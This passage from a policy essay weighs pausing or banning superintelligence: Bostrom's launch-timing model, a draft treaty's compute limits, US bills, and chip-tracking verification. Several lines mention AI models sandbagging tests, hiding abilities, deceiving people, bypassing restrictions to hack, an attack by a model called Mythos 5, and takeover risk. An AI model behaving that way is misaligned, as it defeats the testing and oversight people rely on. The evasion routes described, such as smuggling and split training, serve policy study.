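A hundredfold fall takes about 1.8 years, but the actual decline is uneven. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a new level of performance falls about 75-fold a year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. The last column of the table assumes that the rate slows steadily from the first value to the second and then stays there.

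| Initial cost of an attack | Time to reach $1,000 at a steady 13-fold a year | Time if the fall is fast at first |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 11 months | 7 months |
| $100,000 | 22 months | 16 months |
| $1 million | 32 months | 32 months |

At the steady rate, defenders gain only 11 more months if an attack initially costs ten times as much. If water companies need three years to replace their vulnerable equipment, they will finish too late in every row of the table.

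Toner suggests two ways to gain time. The first is to delay the wide release of a dangerous ability, as companies already do when they keep their best models closed. She objects to relying on such restrictions indefinitely, but not to using them to gain a year or two. The second is to predict the danger earlier. If testers can tell that next year's models will be able to attack water companies, work on defences can begin before any model can do so.

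These figures are rough. Roodman and Bye measured the cost of using a model, but criminals also need access to one that will not refuse to help them. Getting that access could take longer than the table suggests, or much less time if someone publishes the weights of a capable model within months. Their tests also have clear answers, whereas a real attack involves failed attempts and checking, which may not get cheaper as quickly.

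Toner says her argument does not cover AI takeover. People have long adapted to technologies that give criminals more power, but they have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. She also doubts that preparation would be enough if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic upheaval and international conflict.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano wants developers to pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. If he is right about the timing, hardly any of the defences on Toner's list could be ready, and most of those defences would be aimed at human attackers.

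A ban on superintelligence would at first limit the frontier, which Toner considers more practical than limiting a fixed ability. As computing and methods improved, the ban would gradually become a limit on a fixed ability that more and more organisations could reach. Her argument therefore gives supporters of prevention little reason to give up on a temporary ban, but it is a serious problem for a permanent one.

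### Learning by building

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because developers could not have done much with the time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says researchers can learn a great deal from current models about how to build AI well and what happens when they build it badly.

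The replays of Mythos 5's attack are a good example, because researchers could hardly have discovered its biased reasoning about its target by studying a model that could not carry out such an attack. Supporters of the 2023 pause can reply that it had other purposes. The open letter asked developers to agree on shared safety rules and to work with governments on stronger oversight, and neither task requires a powerful model. International inspections in particular take years to set up, so three more years would have been useful.

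Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives a second reason to build. He argues that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds, and he thinks good choices can make the risk very small. A company that builds carefully can also influence other companies. When a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies usually take more interest in the practice after a few such conversations.

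Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that careless developers can make the danger much worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he complains that Amodei asserts, without argument, that good choices would make the risk very small. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate, and points out that a company trying to lead on both safety and capability pushes its competitors to go faster too.

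*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) also identifies four ways alignment research could make large-scale harm more likely. It can speed up capabilities more than safety, give people a false sense of security, or help a malicious owner by making a system more obedient. It can also make a system safe enough for its developer to release but still too dangerous for everyone else, which the paper calls a "dangerous valley".

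A made-up example shows how this last problem arises. Suppose releasing a system would earn its developer $1 billion and benefit other people by $2 billion. A serious failure would cost the developer $2 billion and everyone else $98 billion. On average, the developer profits if the risk of failure is below 50%, but society as a whole gains only if the risk is below 3%. If research cut the risk from 60% to 10%, the developer would therefore release a system it would otherwise have withheld, at a large expected loss to the public. Guest and colleagues think that licensing and other measures can deal with such problems, and that alignment work is very valuable overall.

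The most basic objection to learning by building is that developers may learn the most important lesson too late. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Amodei's argument relies on developers surviving failures and being able to use what they learn. It barely addresses the first system that could cause a failure they would not survive.

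Taken alone, the argument also gives developers no reason ever to stop. Next year's models will be more informative than this year's, so the same reasoning could justify each new model until one escaped control. Amodei avoids this problem by using the argument to support slower development. He still calls stopping or pausing "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to develop powerful AI first. But he thinks extra time is much more valuable now than it was in 2023, because current models are worth studying. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers use it to work on alignment.

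When to take that extra time is partly a mathematical problem. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares an early pause with a later one of the same length. A later pause has two advantages. Stronger models make safety research more productive, and less development remains that could make the results out of date. But developers who wait face all the earlier dangers without that knowledge. In one of the paper's scenarios, a developer uses its whole 12-month lead for a pause and moves research computing to safety, and its safety knowledge grows 2.16 times as fast as usual. The comparison of early and late pauses leaves out the possibility that safety research itself speeds up capabilities, which Guest and colleagues worry about.

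The debate over learning by building is therefore as much about when to stop as about whether to stop. Amodei and a supporter of prevention could both want to halt just before the first system that might cause an irreversible disaster, but disagree about how near that system is and whether anyone would recognise it.

### What delay costs

About 60 million people die every year, many of them from diseases that a much more capable AI might cure. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a ban that delayed those cures by a decade would result in a very large number of preventable deaths.

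*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) takes this reasoning much further. Bostrom, a philosopher whose 2014 book helped start the debate about control, asks when to launch a superintelligence if the aim is to benefit people who are already alive. He says that developing one is more like having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like playing Russian roulette. Everyone alive today will eventually die, mostly from the effects of ageing, and a superintelligence might be able to prevent that.

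His simplest model compares launching with never launching. Let *p* be the probability that the launch kills everyone, *L* the number of years people could expect to live if it succeeded, and *R* the number they have left without it. Launching increases life expectancy if (1 − *p*)*L* is greater than *R*, or in other words if

*p* < 1 − *R*/*L*.

IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) reports that Bostrom puts theoretical life expectancy with superintelligence at 1,200 to 1,400 years. People would live for about 1,400 years on average if medicine kept their yearly risk of death at about 1 in 1,400, roughly that of a healthy young adult. If the average person now has 40 years left, launching superintelligence would increase average life expectancy as long as *p*, the probability that it kills everyone, is below 1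 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

Bostrom does not recommend taking a 97% risk. The simple model counts the thousandth year of someone's life as much as the next one, and few people see it that way. If the value of a life grew with the square root of its length, the highest acceptable risk would fall to about 83%. His more complicated models include this kind of diminishing value, differences in quality of life, and a preference for benefits that come sooner. He still finds that a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

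Building AI later is also usually an option. Waiting gives researchers time to reduce the risk, but some people will die before the launch. To compare these effects in a simplified calculation, suppose the risk is 20% today, 0.75% of people die each year, and a successful launch gives the survivors 1,400 years of life.

1. If safety research reduces the risk by a tenth in the first year, it falls from 20% to 18%. Those two percentage points are worth 28 years of life expectancy to each person.
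2. The 0.75% who die while waiting lose their chance of an 82% probability of 1,400 more years. Averaged over everyone, that is a loss of about 9 years.
3. The survivors also get about one more year of ordinary life, so waiting is clearly better.
4. The following years each reduce the risk by less. Eventually another year of research gains less than the deaths cost, and it is time to launch.

| How much the risk falls each year | Best time to wait | Risk at launch |
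|---|---|---|
| By 1% of its current level | None | 20% |
| By 10% of its current level | 11 years | 6% |
| By 50% of its current level | 4 years | 1% |

The longest delays make sense when safety research progresses at a moderate rate, because waiting achieves too little if progress is very slow and a short wait is enough if it is very fast. People who share all of Bostrom's values could therefore disagree about whether to launch tomorrow or in ten years if they expect safety research to progress at different rates.

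The answer also depends on age. An 80-year-old has about a 5% chance of dying in the next year. In this example, they should prefer to launch immediately unless a year's research would reduce the risk from AI by about four percentage points. A healthy 20-year-old loses almost nothing by waiting. Bostrom finds that giving extra weight to the worst-off people, as many ethical theories do, makes the best launch date even earlier.

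For many values of the inputs, Bostrom concludes that developers should move quickly until they can build such a system, then pause briefly before putting it fully to use. Amodei similarly thinks time is most valuable when there is something to study. Bostrom's strategy relies on containment during the pause, because the dangerous system, or something very close to it, would already exist. An advocate of prevention would say that developers had made the crucial mistake by then. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

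The assumption that matters most is that only people now alive count. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) counted everyone who might ever live and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He cited another paper's speculative estimate that each century of delay in settling space loses at least 10^46 potential lives. But the resources in space will last for billions of years, so even a delay of ten million years would waste less than 1% of them, while extinction would waste them all. On that view, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify waiting that long.

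Bostrom leaves open which view is right. In the preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that he had planned to also analyse the question in terms of reducing extinction risk, but left that out because the paper was already too long. In the discussion of the paper, he says that counting only existing people is not the view he would endorse all things considered, but that it may be one part of a more plausible view. One critic there worried that people would still cite the calculation as a vague reason to speed up, even though it leaves out nearly all the moral and practical problems that matter to policy.

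Supporters of prevention also reply that a ban on superintelligence need not stop companies from using less capable AI to develop drugs, so it would delay only the cures that require superintelligence. They add that the benefit might be much smaller than Bostrom assumes. If a successful launch gave people an average of 100 more years instead of 1,400, the limit on acceptable risk in the simple model would fall from 97% to 60%, and people would lose much less by waiting. An average also doesn't show who bears the risk. Someone who is dying may reasonably accept a dangerous operation, but whoever launched a superintelligence would be making that choice for billions of people who had not agreed to it, including children with most of their lives ahead of them.

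Narayanan and Kapoor would reject this weighing of risks against benefits. They argue that nobody can soundly estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate it from. They see no reliable way to measure the benefits a restriction would prevent, either. They also expect AI's benefits to arrive slowly, as hospitals, companies and laws adapt, which makes their position hard to combine with Bostrom's.

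Delaying AI would do far more harm if the pause never ended. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that AI is advancing quickly because of huge investment, which would be hard to restart once it stopped. The blogger expects a pause to become an "AI winter", a long period with little money or progress, and thinks never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

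Investors might well lose interest during a ban, but cheaper chips and better methods would still make it easier to restart development later, which is why supporters of a ban worry so much about enforcement. The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition that could end only after scientists broadly agreed that development was safe. To reach that agreement, researchers would need someone to keep paying for safety research during the ban, and they would have to make progress without the more powerful models that Amodei thinks they need.

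## What would a ban on dangerous development prohibit?

The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition but leaves lawmakers to decide which acts to forbid. This is hard because nobody can tell from the plans for an AI system how dangerous it will be, and a new model's abilities often surprise even its developers. By the time the danger is clear, the system already exists. A ban therefore has to forbid something that officials can observe earlier and that tends to accompany danger.

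### Stand-ins for danger

Lawmakers could base a ban on training compute, the abilities a model shows in tests, the type of research, or the developer's purpose. Each of these criteria would allow some dangerous work and forbid some harmless work.

| What the law looks at | Dangerous work it could miss | Harmless work it could forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used in training | A small model that uses better methods or imitates a larger model | A huge model that only forecasts the weather |
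| Abilities in tests | A model that does badly on purpose, or gains an ability later from new tools | A model that scores well on tests but can't do the same work outside them |
| Type of research | A breakthrough in a field that nobody thought to list | A training method that would also help hospitals read scans |
| The developer's purpose | A superintelligence that someone builds by accident | A start-up that promises superintelligence but owns eight chips |

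Compute is the easiest to measure, and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. But when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill aimed at the largest models, in 2024, he complained that it covered both too little and too much. The encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* quotes his warning that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill set strict standards for "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

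Abilities are closer to what lawmakers care about, but testers can't measure them until a model exists. Testing unfinished versions helps, unless an ability appears late in training or the model hides it.

A developer's purpose is a poor guide to what a ban should prohibit because a company could create a superintelligence while trying to make a better programming assistant. The names people give AI are no more reliable. President Trump said in September 2026 that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it "sound fake", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

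### A draft treaty

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, have tried to draft a complete ban. Their proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would limit both compute and research, and support those limits with controls on chips.

The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in every other country. Members would keep access to AI hardware for permitted uses. A country that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them, and might face sanctions.

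Each member would promise not to build superintelligence or allow work that brings it materially closer. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test for that, so members would presume that any developer exceeding the compute limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, whatever it says it is doing. Scher and colleagues contrast this with an existing protocol against lasers specifically designed to blind people. That protocol depends on the designer's intent, so it would not stop anyone from making such a weapon by accident.

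The draft sets these limits on training:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.
- Developers who use between 10^22 FLOP and these limits need approval, must accept monitoring, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Training with less than 10^22 FLOP requires no permission.

To see what such numbers mean, a developer can estimate the compute in a training run as

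chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it reaches in practice, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Suppose a company runs 100 chips at 40% utilisation for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, and each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second. That is roughly the speed of NVIDIA's H100, the chip that the draft uses as its unit. The total is

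100 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^23 FLOP.

The company needs approval and a monitor if it is training a new model, but if it is refining an existing one, the run is illegal because it is about 4% over the limit.

The next table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach each limit, assuming the same chip type and utilisation.

| Cluster | 10^22 FLOP (monitoring begins) | 10^23 FLOP (limit for existing models) | 10^24 FLOP (limit for new models) |
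|---|---|---|---|
| 16 chips | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 100 chips | 3 days | 29 days | 9½ months |
| 100,000 chips | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 7 hours |

The limit on new models is so strict that nobody could legally train DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B again from scratch. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, took about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much compute produces a dangerous system, and they think setting it too high would have terrible consequences.

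Governments would also have to locate existing AI chips, track new ones, and make sure any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s was in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Chips would count as one cluster if they were in the same place, had fast connections between them, or worked together on a task. A company could not escape the rule by putting its chips in separate rooms. Every supercomputer would be over the limit, including those that scientists use to study the climate.

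A hidden cluster of 16 chips would take five years to reach the treaty's limit for training a new model, which is probably too slow to be useful. But it would take only six months to exceed the limit on extra training for an existing model, and anyone can download an open-weight model to start from. The chip rule therefore protects much better against secret training from scratch than against secret improvements to existing models.

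### Forbidden research

A fixed limit on compute would become weaker as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute required for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that continued, members could keep the same protection only by shrinking the largest cluster allowed to go unmonitored, from 16 chips to about five after one year and one after two and a half. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it is possible.

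Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research, because they argue that if governments limited only compute, AI would keep improving through better methods. They call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". The rules would cover work that moves general AI towards superintelligence and work that would make violations harder to detect. The draft defines the methods behind frontier models broadly, including network design, the selection of training data and the training procedure, but not prompting, which leaves a model's weights unchanged. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research.

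It would be hard to draw this line in the right place. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, began in 2017 as a better way to translate text. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, it cut the compute required for a given result about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A ban limited to research aimed at superintelligence would not have covered this work, and widening the ban to cover it would have stopped people from improving translation software.

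### What would stay legal, and for how long

Under the treaty, people could keep using existing AI models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars. These exemptions would preserve many of AI's current benefits, but the exemption for existing models depends on how capable those models are when the treaty takes effect.

Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that if someone had already trained a system that could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI development, governments would have to control how people ran models as well as how they trained them. Controls on running models would be more intrusive, and the draft does not focus on them. Since then, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have taken over a large share of the research work at both companies. A government that adopted the draft today would probably have to restrict the use of some existing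 models, or accept that those models might keep finding better training methods during the halt.

The members could change the limits later. A technical body would recommend changes and maintain the list of approved methods, overseen by an Executive Council. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto, so a limit would stay the same if they disagreed about changing it. This would help whichever of them wanted looser rules, because a fixed limit allows more capable models as methods improve. If the research restrictions failed and methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year, after three years a training run of 10^24 FLOP could produce a model that would now take 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

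The halt has no fixed end date, and Scher and colleagues think it might last for decades. They suggest it could end after several years of success in alignment research and an established consensus that the methods would work on a superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious development project under international monitoring. Governments might add other conditions, for example about unemployment or the concentration of power.

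These conditions leave a lot to judgement. American and Chinese officials would have to agree that alignment researchers had succeeded, and if either side refused, the halt would presumably continue. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist, and they propose building up to it in stages, beginning with measures to increase openness and trust.

### Higher limits and legal liability

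Aguirre proposed much higher limits in February 2025, in Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human*. He thinks governments must prohibit a runaway to superintelligence and manage powerful general AI. To prevent a runaway, he would set a starting limit of 10^27 FLOP on the total compute behind any model's output. Developers would have to report any model above 10^25 FLOP.

Aguirre's main limit is a thousand times higher than the draft treaty's limit for new models. The 100,000-chip data centre in the table would take more than nine months to reach it. He would also limit how fast a model runs to 10^20 operations per second, about what 100,000 H100s can do at full speed. This rule would apply to finished models as well as new ones, so it would restrict some of what the draft treaty does not.

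Aguirre admits that compute is only a proxy for capability, and capability is only a proxy for risk. He also says that unless the compute limit is quite low, it is unlikely to prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he describes as AI that combines high capability, generality and autonomy. For these systems he relies more on legal liability. A developer would have to pay for harm even if nobody could prove the developer had been careless, and in some cases its executives could face criminal charges.

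Systems that lacked one of the three properties would get milder treatment. A self-driving car acts on its own but does only one job, so its maker would face the same rules as now. A developer could also earn milder treatment by making a convincing safety case. Aguirre hopes companies would respond by choosing not to build AGI until they could control it.

Liability deters a company only if its leaders think the harm is likely and expect to be around to pay for it, so it would have little effect on a developer who believed its superintelligence was safe. Aguirre proposes liability partly because courts could apply it sooner than a new agency could write rules, but he says it is not the right way to prevent large-scale risks in the long run. He wants an eventual licensing system that requires developers of the most capable models to provide quantitative safety guarantees before they start.

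### Bans on superintelligence by name

Miotti's campaign group, ControlAI, makes a simpler demand in *Superintelligent AI*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligent AI. A campaign can demand this and leave the details to others, but the lawmakers behind the American and British bills have to define what they are banning.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the American bill on 3 September 2026. Their summary of it, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first covers any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing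 or deploying either kind.

The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it, Roll Call reported. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which normally means a court dissolves the company.

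The first definition is much broader than the usual idea of superintelligence. A current model that can write code, answer medical questions and translate dozens of languages might already match human performance across a broad range of tasks, depending on which humans officials compare it with.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) finds another problem in the bill's list of six "precursor" traits, which could lead to superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy, even inside a company, a system that showed any one of them. One is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include deceiving people, modifying its own functions and helping to design weapons of mass destruction. The sponsors said when they introduced the bill that existing models can already automate research and get around restrictions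 to hack into computers, so by their own account it would outlaw today's frontier models.

Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and many specialised ones would presumably remain legal. But if read literally, a trait such as deceiving people could cover a poker program that bluffs.

A company can calculate beforehand whether a training run will exceed 10^24 FLOP, but it can't be sure whether the resulting model will be able to deceive people. Under the Sanders bill, a company might train a model in good faith, then discover in testing that it has a forbidden trait and is therefore illegal. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence, but both happen after training, so the bill would prevent such systems from being built mainly by deterring developers. Reason points out that the penalties also apply to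 reckless violations, so a company that ignored an obvious risk could not claim as a defense that it hadn't meant to create such a system.

The bill's sponsors might not mind if it stopped today's frontier models. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each promised to pause or stop development if their models became too capable for their safeguards, and that none has taken meaningful steps to keep its word. That is a little unfair to Anthropic and OpenAI, which both paused some training in the summer of 2026, but they decided for themselves how much to pause and when to resume.

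The bill has divided people who worry about AI. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several employees of leading AI companies support it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, opposes the bill in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. He wants a federal AI agency and could accept a pause of several years, but he thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far.

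In November 2026 Casar suggested a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would ban only recursive self-improvement. The existing bill, which lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027, uses that term once and does not define it. A narrower bill would have to specify how much AI research AI systems may do. It would change little if it allowed Anthropic's current division of work between AI and people, but forbidding that division would take away tools the company's engineers use every day.

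Sanders's earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), avoided the problem of defining intelligence. It reached the Senate in March and would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed a safety law. Officials can easily see whether someone is building one. But the rule would block a data centre that only ran existing models for hospitals, and companies could still train new models in the data centres they already have.

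### What present law can stop

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, and none requires a developer to get permission before training a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish similar frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

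Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor might find that a company's safeguards were too weak for its next model, but the audit would not itself stop the company from training that model.

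California's law comes closest to restraining a training run, because the state can fine large developers that break their own published frameworks. A company that promised in its framework to stop training under certain conditions, and then continued, could be fined up to $1 million per violation. But the company chooses what to promise, and the fine is tiny compared with the cost of developing a leading model.

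## Could a ban be verified, enforced and kept up?

Each country that signed the draft treaty would want proof that the others were obeying it. Inspectors would have to find secret projects early enough for governments to stop them, and the limits would have to stay effective for years or decades while training methods improved.

### Why inspectors would follow the chips

Building an AI model takes data, methods and computing power. Data and methods are information, which people can easily copy and hide. Computing power comes from chips, which are physical objects, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes it the easiest of the three to control.

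Advanced chips also come from very few plants, fewer than 20 according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). The plants depend on a handful of suppliers for lithography machines and high-speed memory. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) adds that new chip-making processes have usually taken decades to mature, so a country would struggle to set up a secret supply of its own.

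The largest AI data centres are hard to hide. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the biggest known one, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips. The largest sites now need nearly a gigawatt of electricity, enough for about a million American homes, and a gigawatt site takes about two years to build.

Scher and Thiergart advise governments to track chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, and it is hard to tell from outside which ones hold AI chips. The two think a search might find sites with more than 50,000 chips but could easily miss smaller ones.

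### How the checks would fit together

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives inspectors two tasks. They must confirm that declared chips are being used as their owners say, and that nobody is using undeclared chips.

Verification would begin with a register of who owns each chip and where it is. Inspectors would visit the declared sites, count a random sample of the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. New chips would go on the register at the factory. Intelligence agencies would search satellite images, electricity data and intercepted messages for undeclared sites, and whistleblowers could report what the agencies and inspectors had missed.

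Knowing where a chip is doesn't show what it is doing. One solution is for auditors to add up all the work a data centre has declared and check that too little computing time is left over for a forbidden training run. The draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP makes this very demanding. At 40% utilisation, a run of that size would take one H100 about 694,000 hours, but Colossus 2 could finish it in 28 minutes. Auditors who accounted for 99.99% of the site's computing over a year would still have missed enough for almost two forbidden runs.

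Auditors would need evidence about the type of work as well as the amount. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. That link could carry text to users but would be too slow for the group to take part efficiently in a large training run.

Auditors could also repeat a sample of the work to see whether they get the same result. No government would hand its rival the code and data for this, so Harack and colleagues propose a way to check them in private:

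1. While the chips run, a trusted device records a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, for each piece of data and software. The code reveals nothing about the contents, but it would not match if anyone changed them later.
2. The country being checked brings the originals to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together.
3. Computers there compare the originals with the recorded codes, which shows whether they are the ones the chips really used.
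4. The computers then test whether the work obeyed the rules, and send out only the result.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks that could back one another up. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

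Suppose each of the six layers has a 50% chance of exposing a secret project. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5^6, or about 98%. But if the project's staff are all loyal and well hidden, the three layers that depend on people might fail together. Counting those three as a single layer lowers the chance to about 94%. Baker and colleagues admit that it is unclear how effective these layers are, because that depends on how many people know about the violation and how well they can lie.

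### How long the system would take to build

The simplest checks could start soon, but the checks that would reveal the most about how chips are used don't exist yet in a form that governments could trust.

| Check | Estimated time to build |
|---|---|
| Chip register | Under a year (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Inspections of declared sites | None, if governments allow access (Scher and Thiergart) |
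| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Little preparation (Baker and colleagues) |
| Monitoring devices added beside existing chips | From several months (Harack and colleagues) to two or three years, including fitting them (Scher and Thiergart) |
| New security features inside chips | At least two years, then more than a year to replace most older chips (Scher and Thiergart) |

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but that governments could do so after five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner. In *AI Verification* (April 2026), Harack still expected a robust system to take a few years. Some recent chips can already process data that only one side can see, using software that both sides have approved, and Anthropic, AISI and the nonprofit OpenMined have demonstrated a version of this. Harack thinks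 it is good enough for commercial secrets but doubts that it would withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

Work on the missing devices has started on a small scale. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, from the hardware firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot, which runs on a single rack of chips. Amodo makes such devices, so it has a commercial reason to be hopeful. Another company, Lucid Computing, is letting a government-funded team attack its equipment and publish the results, including the failures.

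A treaty signed today would therefore have to rely at first on human inspectors, who would need to enter data centres and perhaps see code that companies and armies regard as secret. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, countries could switch off their AI chips and let inspectors from rival countries confirm it, but they would then lose the use of existing models too.

### Hidden and smuggled chips

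The United States has restricted exports of its best AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have evaded the restrictions on a large scale. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 they had brought in chips with the computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s. Its middle estimate, 660,000, is equivalent to about 3% of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's.

Trade records also suggest that chips are being smuggled. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips. The Korea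 Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) adds that Megaspeed, a company under investigation, had blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments. Nvidia said it had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips.

For a ban, the absolute number of hidden chips matters more than their share, so a 3% loss that might be tolerable in most kinds of trade could be too large. If 660,000 H100s worked together at 40% utilisation, they would reach 10^27 FLOP, the limit Aguirre proposed, in about six weeks. Just 660 of them could reach the draft treaty's limit in the same time. Inspectors could therefore find 99.9% of 660,000 smuggled chips and still leave enough for a violation.

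This record probably makes a treaty look harder to enforce than it would be. The American government is now trying to stop a trade in chips that China has little reason to prevent. Under a treaty, China would have promised to find the chips, and would want the United States to do the same. But Barnett warns that governments might stockpile chips before a ban began or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. Government stockpiles would be a harder problem than smuggling, because the government hiding the chips would also control the local police.

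Some American lawmakers want chips to help report their own location. A server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres from the server. Delaying the reply can make the chip seem further away than it is, but nothing can make it seem closer. The weak point is the secret digital key that proves the chip's identity, because anyone who extracted it could have a different machine reply in the chip's place.

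Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him the company could do what the bill requires, although its industry association had called the measures "potentially infeasible" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The bill lets officials choose among methods that include location signals and "periodic" inspections. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman objects that periodic inspections could let the people being inspected move anything incriminating off the site before each visit, and that officials would have up to a year to impose any requirement. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training and read the version that a House committee passed in March.

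### Training spread over many sites

Developers usually train a large model in one place because the chips have to exchange enormous amounts of data. Researchers are finding ways to train with much less communication, so a secret project could divide the work among small sites. Under the draft treaty, 16 H100s may run without monitoring. If splitting up the work lost no efficiency, about 63 such groups could reach 10^24 FLOP in a month. The treaty would treat them as one illegal cluster, but each site would look legal to an inspector who didn't know about the others.

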